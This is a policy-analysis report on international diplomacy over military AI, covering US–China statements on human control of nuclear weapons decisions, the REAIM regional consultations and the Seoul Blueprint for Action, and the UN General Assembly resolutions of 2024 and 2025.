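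In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the United States and China had made this statement on human control for the first time. When reporters asked whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, Sullivan told them to ask the Chinese, and added only that the agreement had not existed when the presidents met at Woodside, California, a year earlier. At Woodside, the presidents had agreed to work together on AI risk. The two governments had since held talks on AI and co-sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions on it.

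Sullivan did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in this field, and he thought human control over the decision was a straightforward place to start. That is a reasonable case for a diplomatic opening, but on his account the sentence addressed a danger neither government considered imminent.

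The presidents agreed on much less than the three Western states had promised in 2022. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the actions that inform or carry out that decision. Either country could let an AI model judge whether a radar track was a missile, or rank the options put to its president, without contradicting the sentence, although the United States had set itself a stricter standard in its posture review. The presidents did not define human control, agree on a way to verify it or set a date for further talks. Sullivan said that he was not predicting further steps and that it would be up to China whether to take them.

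China may have accepted the Lima sentence because it is so narrow. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an article from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, reproduces Alice Saltini's comparison of how American, Chinese and Russian sources discuss AI in nuclear command. The Chinese sources stress better strategic early warning, command decision-making and missile guidance. A promise covering every action that informs a nuclear decision would have applied to the first two areas, but the Lima sentence applies to them only if a machine makes the final decision. Some Chinese experts have warned against relying too heavily on AI, so China's reluctance to promise more does not mean that everyone in Beijing wants to automate.

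### What survived the change of administration

When a reporter asked whether President-elect Donald Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan answered that Biden's team had "no assurances of any kind". The following month, Congress gave the principle some support in American law, which does not bind China. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 states that it is American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle of keeping a human in the loop.

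*UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), a review from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes a rapid shift under Trump from multilateral leadership on military AI to a more isolationist approach. There was more continuity on nuclear command. Two months into Trump's term, General Cotton gave the Senate his assurance about human judgement, but he was describing American practice and did not renew a commitment to Beijing.

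In September 2026 two Democrats, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, wrote to Trump before his meeting with Xi. The National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control* reports that they asked him to obtain China's commitment to the human-in-the-loop principle that the United States already followed. Xi had affirmed a similar principle in Lima less than two years earlier, but the two lawmakers, who had written Section 1638, evidently did not consider the matter settled.

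Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Trump administration calls AI "SI", for superintelligence. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) quotes Bessent as adding that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". It also describes a joint declaration in which Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

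This only partly reaffirms the Lima sentence, which was narrow but had been published by both governments. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Bessent's account covers all military decisions, so it would logically include nuclear use, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and nobody has explained which actions count as major. The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should together ensure that AI remains under human control. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has said how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

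### Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Russia published no equivalent of the 2022 commitment in the period, and there is no sign that it took up Dean's invitation. Depp expected Moscow to resist such a commitment because it champions nuclear systems in which the extent of human control is unclear. The Russian sources in Saltini's comparison describe AI as already in use for decision support in daily activities and combat management, and suggest it could help detect threats quickly, predict damage and plan retaliation. Because these sources discuss possibilities and conventional uses as well as nuclear ones, they are poor evidence of what Russian nuclear forces have installed. Russia also had fewer occasions to state a position, since the organisers of the summits in The Hague and Seoul did not invite it.

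India, Pakistan and Israel had made no statement on human control of nuclear weapons by March 2024, according to Depp, and none had endorsed the American declaration. Their silence does not show that they planned to automate. According to the Observer Research Foundation's article, there is little indication that India will move towards automation in its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because political leaders keep close control of the weapons and the country's defence AI industry is still young. The article also recommends that India upgrade its nuclear command and avoid doctrinal rigidity as its rivals change. If the government wants that flexibility, it has a reason to avoid detailed promises. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and a public statement about who controls their use would amount to an admission that it has them.

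North Korea made no known commitment on AI, but its September 2022 law on nuclear forces gives the country's leader all decisive powers over the weapons. The law also provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike, following a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" need not mean that a machine launches the missiles, since officers could carry out standing orders. But the leader would have made the decision before the attack, perhaps years before, and nobody would have to decide again once it came. Whether that counts as human control depends on how long before a launch a person may make the decision, which the 2022 commitments do not specify.

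### Can anyone check?

Experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, including China and Russia, had meanwhile been discussing these matters unofficially. Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy ran the dialogue from 2022 to 2024, with support from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and Normandy for Peace. It consisted of four in-person meetings, several online conferences and separate consultations with the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. The last meeting was the Geneva roundtable of December 2024, held three weeks after the two presidents met. Political leaders, military officials, strategic experts and AI specialists discussed how to make the Lima agreement work.

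The participants considered two principles besides human control over decisions and over the assessment of AI output: operators should be able to understand how an algorithm reached its result, and any use of AI should respect international humanitarian law. They saw transparency between states as an ideal that would be hard to achieve because it would need robust verification, which did not seem practical in the short term.

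International limits on AI in nuclear command would be difficult to verify. Satellites that can count missile silos cannot show what software runs in a command centre. Inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, and an update could change the software after they left. Even full access to the code would not show whether an officer weighs a recommendation or simply approves it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists the difficulty of verifying international limits among its guiding principles and recommends that states manage the risks through limits they impose on themselves.

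The opposing argument is that a promise can influence a government even if nobody can check that the government keeps it. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani make this case for non-binding texts in general. They point out that none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, and infer that at least some wanted to avoid the expectations it might create. The inference is plausible, though the governments also gave other reasons. The 2022 sentence had some influence of this kind before the 2025 vote. American officials reused it in the draft declaration, cited it when they pressed China and Russia, and eventually secured agreement to part of it in Lima.

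The lack of verification matters more for some promises than for others. A promise to leave the launch decision to humans is likely to hold without inspectors, because leaders have little wish to give that decision up. Governments have more reason to automate warning and advice. The broader 2022 commitment covers these uses of AI, which most need checking, but includes no way to check them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued to VOA in 2026 for clear limits on which decisions must stay with people. A state could set such limits for its own forces without a treaty, but its rivals would have only its word that it had done so.

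## The first regional consultations and the Seoul summit, 2024

South Korea and the Netherlands organised five regional consultations between February and June 2024 to gather governments' views before the second REAIM summit, in Seoul that September. They held four in person, each with at least one co-host from the region, and ran the meeting for Europe and North America online.

| Region | Place and dates | Regional co-hosts | Local partner |
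|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Singapore, 26–27 February | Singapore | S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) |
| South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia | Istanbul, 22–23 May | Türkiye | National Defence University of Türkiye |
| Europe and North America | Online, 30 May | – | – |
| Africa | Nairobi, 5–6 June | Kenya | Kenya Defence Forces and National Defence University–Kenya |
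| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago, 13–14 June | Chile and Costa Rica | Law faculty of the University of Chile |

The fullest public account is Afina's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*. She attended all five meetings for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, and wrote the report before the summit.

### How a consultation worked

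The in-person meetings took two days. On the first day, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates in conflicts, led a forecasting exercise in which participants worked through scenarios. In one, a government was buying a foreign AI system for surveillance and reconnaissance. In another, commanders had to decide quickly under high tension. A third concerned police software trained on public databases and synthetic data.

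On the second day, governments presented their national views and discussed them with invited experts. The organisers gave every region the same six questions:

- What are the region's most important challenges in using military AI responsibly?
- What helps or hinders cooperation, within the region and beyond it?
- How does the region think international humanitarian law applies to military AI?
- What is each state doing in practice, and what can others learn from it?
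- What should international discussions deal with first?
- What should the next steps in governance be?

None of the questions mentions nuclear weapons.

Singapore's Ministry of Defence hosted the first of these meetings. RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024) reports that officials from 15 countries took part, including the Netherlands. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024) lists the others as the two Asian hosts (Singapore and South Korea), Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Mongolia, New Zealand, Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Three of the participating countries, China, India and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan had not endorsed the Call to Action at The Hague. Both foreign and defence ministries sent officials, so the people who negotiate texts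 met colleagues from the ministries that would have to apply them. Youn Jong Kwon, the South Korean foreign ministry's director-general for non-proliferation and nuclear affairs, opened the meeting by urging governments to establish norms that balanced the benefits of military AI against its risks. Brigadier-General Frederick Choo of Singapore's defence ministry made a similar argument in the keynote.

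Little of what the officials said at the meetings is public. The organisers issued short press notices, and Afina's report gives UNIDIR's reflections rather than minutes. She usually attributes a view to "some states" or to a whole region. Her account shows that some Asian governments considered nuclear affairs a priority, but not whether China, India or Pakistan was among them. Anonymity may well have made officials franker, but it also prevents outsiders from holding a government to what it said.

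The South Korean officials who attended the consultations could pass views on to the drafters. Ambassador Lee Won Ik headed the team preparing the summit, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). He was due in Nairobi two days after chairing a planning meeting in Seoul, and *Nairobi hosts first workshop on responsible use of AI in military* (Mwende, 2024) listed him among the speakers there. After the Santiago meeting, the last of the round, the South Korean government said it would incorporate the opinions it had gathered into its preparations. The hosts could also use the written summary in Afina's report.

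The consultations reached governments that the Hague summit had missed. Mwende names twelve African countries that joined Kenya in Nairobi: Burundi, Cameroon, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Morocco, Namibia, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. Of these, only Morocco and Rwanda had endorsed the Call to Action. Fourteen Latin American and Caribbean governments were represented in Santiago, and eleven had not endorsed it, including Brazil, Mexico, Jamaica, and Trinidad and Tobago.

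### Where the regions agreed

Afina identified six points on which governments in most or all regions agreed. They thought military AI offered opportunities and that its use had to comply with international law and ethics. They wanted people to remain accountable, companies and researchers to be involved, regions to keep talking among themselves, and poorer countries to get help with training and expertise. She called this "nuanced convergence", and the qualifier is fair, because the agreement often broke down once governments discussed details.

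Governments generally considered human involvement necessary for accountability, but some argued that a human in the loop was sometimes neither feasible nor desirable, for instance when AI defends a network against a cyberattack. They said the commander remains responsible anyway. Governments also disagreed about the role of companies and civil society. Some believed that only states had the right to write norms and that everyone else should help carry them out, while others wanted industry and civil society to have a place in the formal talks. Although every government favoured "responsible" military AI, Afina found no consensus on what the word means.

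### Where they differed

Each region's view of military AI followed from its own security problems. Asian governments talked a great deal about the sea, where communication links with vessels are hard to maintain and autonomous functions are therefore attractive. Governments that buy systems abroad wanted thorough acceptance tests to make sure the equipment works in local waters. The discussion in Istanbul focused more on non-state armed groups. Governments there asked how to hold such groups accountable when they use AI, whether a manufacturer is liable if a system malfunctions, and how to compensate civilian victims.

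African governments were also concerned about armed groups. Afina cites an estimate by the Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for humanitarian law, that the continent had more than 30 armed conflicts involving them. But African participants put more weight on human rights, particularly those in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, and on what Afina calls contextualisation, meaning that rules for military AI should take account of local technology, politics and security. They generally prioritised a regional instrument over a global one. On this view, international rules should stay general, with regional rules more specific and national strategies the most specific. Many African governments were waiting for the African Union's continental AI strategy, which ministers adopted eleven days after the Nairobi consultation. Kenya's military leadership wanted rules as well as capability,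 and General Charles Kahariri, the chief of its defence forces, told the meeting that a comprehensive regulatory framework was essential.

In Latin America and the Caribbean, where wars between states are rare, governments were mainly concerned with organised crime. Brazil, Chile and Mexico prioritised legal requirements and technical solutions, while Costa Rica, which has no army, emphasised the political process and new norms. A third group, which Afina does not name, agreed that regulation was needed but feared that prohibitions would hinder their fight against armed groups that were themselves using AI. Sixteen months earlier, the region's governments had called for prohibitions in the Belén Communiqué.

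Governments in all regions disagreed about what the talks should lead to. Some wanted a new treaty on military AI, while others wanted to finish the work on autonomous weapons first or thought existing law was enough. Some valued talks outside the UN for their flexibility, and others feared such talks would undermine the UN. In Asia, some participants wanted to ban AI for highly destructive uses, and others wanted to judge case by case. European and North American governments were split between binding rules modelled on the European Union's AI Act and voluntary rules that would not hamper innovation. Supporters of voluntary rules opposed even a document that might lead to a treaty later.

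Afina argues repeatedly that such differences need not prevent an aligned international approach, and may be desirable. Her argument works for differences of emphasis. If African governments stress human rights law and Asian governments stress maritime law, a single text can mention both. It works less well for the dispute over a treaty, because a government that wants negotiations to begin cannot be reconciled with one that opposes any step towards a treaty. It may also matter that three of the summit's hosts, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, help fund the UNIDIR programme that produced the report. However, UNIDIR is autonomous, and Afina describes the disagreements openly.

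### What counts as military, and what was said about nuclear weapons

Governments did not agree on what the "military domain" includes. At the Santiago consultation the organisers widened the subject to cover law enforcement, border security and transnational crime. Some regions treat operations against organised crime as military work, and others as policing. A text limited to the military domain could therefore apply to an AI surveillance system when a navy uses it to find smugglers, but not when police do. Afina recommended that governments think further about where the boundary lies.

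The question mattered in practice in the Caribbean, where small states had consented to larger powers' help in fighting crime. According to Afina, the larger powers often used AI without explaining how, which made it hard for the host government to hold anyone responsible for what the technology did. She suggested transparency standards for such cross-border operations. These standards would have little effect if they applied only to armed forces.

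Nuclear weapons received much less attention. In Asia, some governments gave priority to strategic stability and nuclear affairs, while others worried more about malicious actors obtaining AI or about its humanitarian effects. In Africa, some wanted to deal first with the risks, possibly existential, of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, while others considered this less relevant to their region. Both positions are understandable, because no African state has nuclear weapons or a nuclear command system to regulate, but a nuclear war elsewhere could still harm people in Africa. Afina reports no common position on human control of nuclear weapons in any region, and the subject is not among the six points of agreement she lists.

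### The Seoul summit and the Blueprint for Action

South Korea hosted the summit on 9 and 10 September 2024 with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Two of these co-hosts had also held consultations. According to *Minister for Defence Attends 2nd REAIM Summit* (Singapore Ministry of Defence, 2024), 96 countries were represented at the opening. The summit included 47 smaller sessions and an exhibition by Korean companies, and governments endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the closing session on the second day.

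The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has an introduction and twenty numbered paragraphs in three parts, which match the themes of the summit's three plenary sessions. In the first part, on international peace and security, the endorsers recognise that AI could improve precision and help protect civilians, but could also contribute to miscalculation, escalation or an arms race. They give particular attention to five uses: weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The Blueprint includes the words "weapon" and "nuclear", neither of which appeared in the Call to Action.

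The second part covers how to put responsible AI into practice. States should follow international law, including human rights law where it applies, and should adopt national strategies and legislation. The text also sets out six principles. Military AI should be ethical and "human-centric", lawful, and reliable enough to trust, and the people who work with it should be able to understand and trace its outputs. Humans remain responsible and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. They must also keep "appropriate human involvement" in the development and use of AI, with "appropriate measures" on human judgement and control over the use of force. The endorsers also encourage legal reviews and confidence-building measures, but add that none of this should hamper research and innovation.

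In the third part, on future governance, they call for open and inclusive discussions, help for developing countries, more talks on managing military data, and coordination among the many existing forums.

The Blueprint requires little of states. Its paragraphs begin with verbs such as "affirm", "recognise" and "stress", and only three begin with "commit". In those three, states commit to further discussions about measures for responsible AI, more cooperation on capacity-building, and continued global and regional dialogue. A government could keep all three promises by attending meetings and contributing to training. The Blueprint mentions testing, evaluation and risk reduction only in general terms and leaves the methods to later talks. In *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, however, Lee reported the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as saying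 that it laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make.

### The sentence on nuclear weapons

The nuclear commitment is in the second half of paragraph 5, after a passage on preventing AI from helping anyone, including terrorist groups, acquire weapons of mass destruction. The endorsers consider human "control and involvement" especially crucial for every action "critical to informing and executing" a state's sovereign decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. This wording comes from the working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to the 2022 NPT review conference so, like the paper, it covers warning and assessment and does not define its main terms.

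The only addition to the 2022 wording is the closing phrase, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". It seems to address the objection that agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons legitimises them, which had reportedly led to the removal of the nuclear sentence from the American declaration a year earlier. The phrase lets a government endorse human control and still hold that nobody should have nuclear weapons.

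Press reports made the commitment sound simpler and stronger than it was. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) began by saying that the summit had agreed that humans should make the key decisions on nuclear use, and its quotation left out the part about informing and executing those decisions. GZERO Media described a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control". But the text calls human control and involvement crucial, which is weaker than promising to maintain them, and it allows software to take part in every stage from warning to launch as long as people remain involved and in control.

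### Who endorsed the Blueprint

Sixty-one states endorsed it, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). That is four more than are on the official list for the Call to Action. According to Lee, roughly 30 governments attended but did not endorse it.

*Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) lists four of the nine nuclear-armed states among the endorsers: the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan. The three Western governments had already committed to human control of nuclear weapons. Pakistan had not, and as of six months earlier it had made no known public statement on the subject. Its endorsement was therefore the only new commitment to human control from a nuclear-armed state, though the text was non-binding and the commitment was one clause among twenty paragraphs.

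China sent a delegation, which joined the ministers' discussion, but did not endorse the Blueprint. Its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment. The nuclear sentence is an obvious possible reason. China had endorsed the Call to Action, which has no such sentence, and two months after the summit, in Lima, Xi Jinping accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but not over the actions that inform it. This suggests that Beijing objected to the broader commitment. China may also have disliked other parts of the Blueprint. It refers to human control over the use of force in general, and it lists the American declaration, which China had not endorsed, among the initiatives that should complement one another. China had also said at The Hague that it preferred to work through the UN. Without an official explanation, it is impossible to tell how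 much each of these mattered.

Not every government that attended a consultation went on to endorse the Blueprint. Of the 15 at the Singapore meeting, at least six endorsed it: Australia (which appears in *International Guidelines for Military AI*), Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. At least five did not, namely China and four states that had not endorsed it by January 2025 (Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam).

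At the summit itself, Malaysia's representative had warned that the definition of responsible military AI "may be highly political" and that states with geopolitical advantages would lobby to shape it (Bernama, 2024). He said the result would be biased and exploitative if the process was not inclusive and universal. Malaysia had been consulted in February, but this had evidently not removed the worry. By contrast, Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, said his government endorsed the Blueprint because it was in line with Singapore's national and defence policies (Singapore Ministry of Defence, *Dr Ng*, 2024).

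### From the consultations to the Blueprint

Some passages of the Blueprint closely match what governments said in the consultations. African participants had insisted that rules take account of local conditions. The endorsers recognise in paragraph 14 that states and regions are at different stages of adopting military AI and have different security concerns, and paragraph 7 includes "regional instruments" among the relevant legal frameworks. The African Charter would be one example.

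Governments in Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago had expressed concern about armed groups, and paragraph 6 of the Blueprint similarly deals with keeping military AI away from "irresponsible actors". The consultations had also produced the qualification that access controls should not unfairly disadvantage states with few resources, which stood to gain most from cheap and open AI for security and defence. The Blueprint includes a narrower qualification, which protects fair access only to the benefits of AI in "non-military domains". This wording gives no assurance to a poor country that wants inexpensive AI for coastal patrols run by its navy.

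Capacity-building is weaker evidence that the consultations influenced the Blueprint. Every region had asked for it, and it takes up two paragraphs of the Blueprint, but the Call to Action had already recognised that developing countries needed international exchange, so the hosts could have written those paragraphs without the consultations. The consultations added detail, such as standardised training with certificates and regular, formal arrangements for exchanging information, but neither of these is in the Blueprint.

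Similarities between two texts do not prove that one influenced the other. No public record shows which meeting led to which change in the draft, and governments could also have made their points to the hosts in private. The evidence suggests that the nuclear sentence did not come from the consultations, because governments in Asia and Africa had mentioned the subject without agreeing on it, and the wording already existed. Afina's report shows at most that some of them considered AI in nuclear command important enough to discuss.

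The Blueprint omits other matters raised in the consultations. It does not define the military domain or set transparency standards for operations in other countries. It also does not mention a treaty, although governments in several regions had wanted one. This omission allowed governments that disagreed about a treaty to endorse the same text.

### The argument over follow-up

Manoj Harjani made the most detailed criticism of the Blueprint four months later, in RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). He thought the Blueprint was an important step in building norms, but objected that it gave no guidance on implementation, created no institution and committed no money. For example, it encourages states to carry out legal reviews of new weapons, but this will not help a government that has no one able to do them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions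 requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but it does not say how, and Harjani notes that only a few countries have the expertise. Software with many uses is also harder to review than a missile.

Harjani proposed that each of the five co-hosts lead a working group on one issue, and that endorsing governments pay for a larger role for the Global Commission. He also suggested making the regional consultations permanent and funding the work region by region, because governments might be more willing to pay for a body they could influence. The working groups for endorsers of the American declaration had stopped after one government changed. Dividing the leadership among five governments would reduce that risk, but would not by itself secure funding.

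By the time the summit closed in September, the Blueprint's defenders had already presented it as an early step rather than a finished scheme. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (Cho, 2024), the South Korean foreign minister called it a foundation and said the next task was to turn its principles into concrete actions. Giacomo Persi Paoli, the head of UNIDIR's security and technology programme, told Reuters that it was an incremental step and that the organisers would risk driving many countries away "by going too fast, too soon". Brekelmans added that the Blueprint would never have every country's support.

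The endorsements give Persi Paoli's argument some support. The Blueprint goes only a little further than the Call to Action, yet China endorsed the Call but not the Blueprint. Mandatory reviews or compulsory contributions would probably have led more governments to withhold their endorsement. But his argument only partly answers Harjani's complaint, because willing governments could have set up working groups or a training fund without requiring the others to join. Harjani also doubted whether REAIM had a future, since no host had yet been announced for a third summit. Later events supported the defenders on that point. The hosts held more consultations in 2025, Spain held the third summit in 2026, and, according to The Standard's *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa*, Nairobi is to host the fourth in April 2027.

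South Korean officials told Reuters that after the Seoul summit they would raise military AI at the UN General Assembly in October, on the basis of the Blueprint. South Korea and the Netherlands then led the drafting of what became resolution 79/239. China and the other governments that had declined to endorse the Blueprint would have a vote on the resolution.

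## Military AI on the General Assembly's agenda, 2024 to 2025

The Netherlands and South Korea introduced a draft resolution on military AI in the First Committee in autumn 2024, soon after the Seoul summit, and more than 60 delegations co-sponsored it. Until then, UN discussions of military AI had dealt only with autonomous weapons, according to UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*. According to the UN press account *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the Dutch delegate called for a balanced approach that took account of as many positions as possible, and the South Korean delegate said they wanted to bring many countries into the dialogue.

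Russia was not invited to either REAIM summit, and about 30 governments attended the Seoul summit without endorsing the Blueprint. In the General Assembly's First Committee, all of these states could vote and explain their votes on the record. The resolution's sponsors therefore needed a text that most of the UN's 193 members could accept, including many that had no part in writing the Blueprint.

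### Resolution 79/239

The committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. China, which had declined to endorse the Blueprint that September, neither opposed the draft nor abstained. The full Assembly adopted the text on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. It was the Assembly's first resolution on the topic, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

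The main legal statement in resolution 79/239 is that international law applies "to matters governed by it" at every stage in the life cycle of military AI, from design to decommissioning. The Assembly named the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and international human rights law. Humanitarian law governs how parties to a conflict may fight and whom they must protect, while human rights law limits how states treat people more generally. The statement rules out the argument that AI falls into a legal gap, but it adds no new rule. The phrase "to matters governed by it" lets each government argue that a particular body of law does not govern a particular use.

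The Assembly also encouraged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI from humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives. The risks it named included an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the technology to armed groups. It called on states to share knowledge with developing countries on a voluntary basis, and resolved to bridge the divides between countries over "responsible" military AI. Several governments later objected to the word "responsible", which the sponsors had taken from REAIM.

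The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on what military AI means for peace and security, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and to report back within a year. This focus avoided duplicating the CCW talks and the Assembly's separate resolutions on autonomous weapons. It also directed attention to uses such as intelligence analysis and decision support, which had no UN forum of their own.

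### Who replied

On 12 February 2025, the Office for Disarmament Affairs asked all member and observer states for submissions. By 11 April, 31 states and the European Union had replied. The Secretary-General summarised their replies and annexed them to his report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (United Nations, 2025). The equivalent request on autonomous weapons a year earlier had produced 58 submissions.

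Fifteen of the 31 states were European, counting Russia. Egypt was the only African government to reply in time, although thirteen had taken part in the Nairobi consultation, and no Caribbean government replied. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights sent its views, as did UNIDIR, the ICRC, a dozen civil society groups and one company, Microsoft. An equal right to take part in a UN process evidently did not lead to equal participation, and the regional consultations had drawn more African governments than the UN's written request did.

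Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states answered the questionnaire: China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. Russia answered even though it had voted against the resolution. North Korea and the United States are not listed as respondents. The United States had voted for the resolution but did not answer by the deadline. A new administration had taken office in Washington three weeks before the letter went out.

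### What the governments wanted

The Secretary-General's summary of the replies does not name states. Governments broadly agreed that international law applied, that people had to remain responsible, and that military AI covered more than autonomous weapons. Many thought AI could make operations more precise and spare civilians, but many also feared that it would leave less time for decisions and make escalation more likely.

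States disagreed about human control. Many stressed its importance, and some used the established phrases "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Others thought these concepts were too poorly defined, and one objection was that "meaningful human control" could hamper legitimate research. Some governments preferred a binding framework, while others saw no need for new law at present. Several also opposed norms for "responsible" development and use, noting that these lacked consensus support.

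In its reply, Argentina supported human control but was wary of regulation. It described AI as a legitimate tool for defence, particularly for non-lethal tasks such as logistics, intelligence processing, cyberdefence and training. It wanted "significant human control" as a condition of policy, and "verifiable safeguards". It also wanted to avoid general or premature rules that would limit defensive technology, and to distinguish clearly between lethal and non-lethal uses. It added that it had dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, a broad 2024 UN agreement that resolution 79/239 cites in its preamble.

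Russia, India, Iran, Egypt and Mexico also replied, and all five explained their positions in the First Committee on 6 November 2025, when it voted on the follow-up resolution. Their quotations and positions below come from UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript rather than an official record. Argentina's position comes from its written reply.

| State | Main position | Vote on the 2025 draft in committee |
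|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Human control over critical decisions, but no premature regulation | Abstained |
| Egypt | Stronger wording on human control, and priority for risks over opportunities | In favour |
| India | Humanitarian law governs armed conflict, and human rights law creates no obligations there | In favour |
| Iran | Too early to say that existing law fully applies; no monopoly on the technology | Abstained |
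| Mexico | Clear references to human control, and no "responsible use" until states agree what it means | In favour |
| Russia | Study how existing law applies to AI-based weapons, and do not exaggerate the risks | Against |

Iran and Mexico both objected to the word "responsible". Iran saw a "selective and restrictive tendency" in it that could keep technology from developing countries. Mexico suspected that countries already using military AI were deciding for everyone else what counted as responsible, and that the result would be too permissive. Its delegate said Mexico wanted new technology to serve human development, not to make the military machine more efficient. Replacing the word would not satisfy both governments, because Iran wants fewer restrictions and Mexico wants more.

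Nuclear command received little attention. Argentina's reply does not mention it, and the other five governments did not mention it in these statements either, although the committee had a separate draft on the subject before it. Nuclear command takes up one of the 51 paragraphs in the Secretary-General's summary. Several states stressed human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, and worried about AI being added to nuclear command. The summary also mentions the 2022 commitment to human control, but does not name the three governments that made it, two of which, France and the United Kingdom, were among those that replied. Some respondents wanted the Conference on Disarmament to take up AI in relation to nuclear weapons.

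### The Secretary-General's conclusions

In his conclusions to the report, dated 5 June 2025, Guterres called the Assembly's affirmation of international law an important baseline, but said that important questions remained about how the law applies. He was worried about reported uses of AI in current wars, especially where it facilitated fighting in densely populated areas. Although the report focused on other uses of AI, he also returned to autonomous weapons, calling machines with the power to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant".

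He urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on the use of nuclear weapons. Like the Lima sentence, this covers only the decision, so it is narrower than the 2022 commitment that his summary cites. He gave no reason for this wording, but he may have chosen it because China had already accepted it and the other nuclear-armed states would find it easy to accept.

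The Secretary-General was more ambitious about procedure, recommending that the Assembly take "concrete steps" at its next session towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" to deal with the whole subject. He noted that states had discussed military AI largely outside the UN, and that the resolution and his report were first steps towards changing this. In their replies, several states had supported such a process, for example an open-ended working group, which all UN members can join and which usually meets over several years. Others thought a new UN process inappropriate for now, or insisted that any process had to work by consensus.

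### Resolution 80/58

In autumn 2025 the Netherlands and South Korea proposed something much smaller, three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Their new draft, which became resolution 80/58, otherwise repeated much of the earlier one. At the exchanges, states would discuss the Secretary-General's report, including the opportunities and challenges of military AI, proposals for norms and possible next steps. International organisations, the ICRC, academics, civil society groups and companies could also take part. The UN Secretariat estimated the cost at about $78,000: $65,700 for interpretation and documents, $9,500 for travel and $2,400 for technicians. It warned that even these exchanges would depend on the UN having enough cash.

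Before voting on the whole text, the committee voted separately on fourteen of its paragraphs and kept them all. The least popular paragraph, which set the length of the meeting and opened it to outsiders, passed by 143 votes to 4, with Argentina, Israel, Russia and the United States against.

The committee approved the whole draft by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to its chair's announcement and the official United Nations voting record, which names the 163 states in favour. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) instead gives 166 votes in favour. The voting record notes later corrections to some votes on other drafts but none to this one, so 163 is the correct figure. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions,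 Decisions of Its First Committee*. On the same day it adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, by a much narrower margin.

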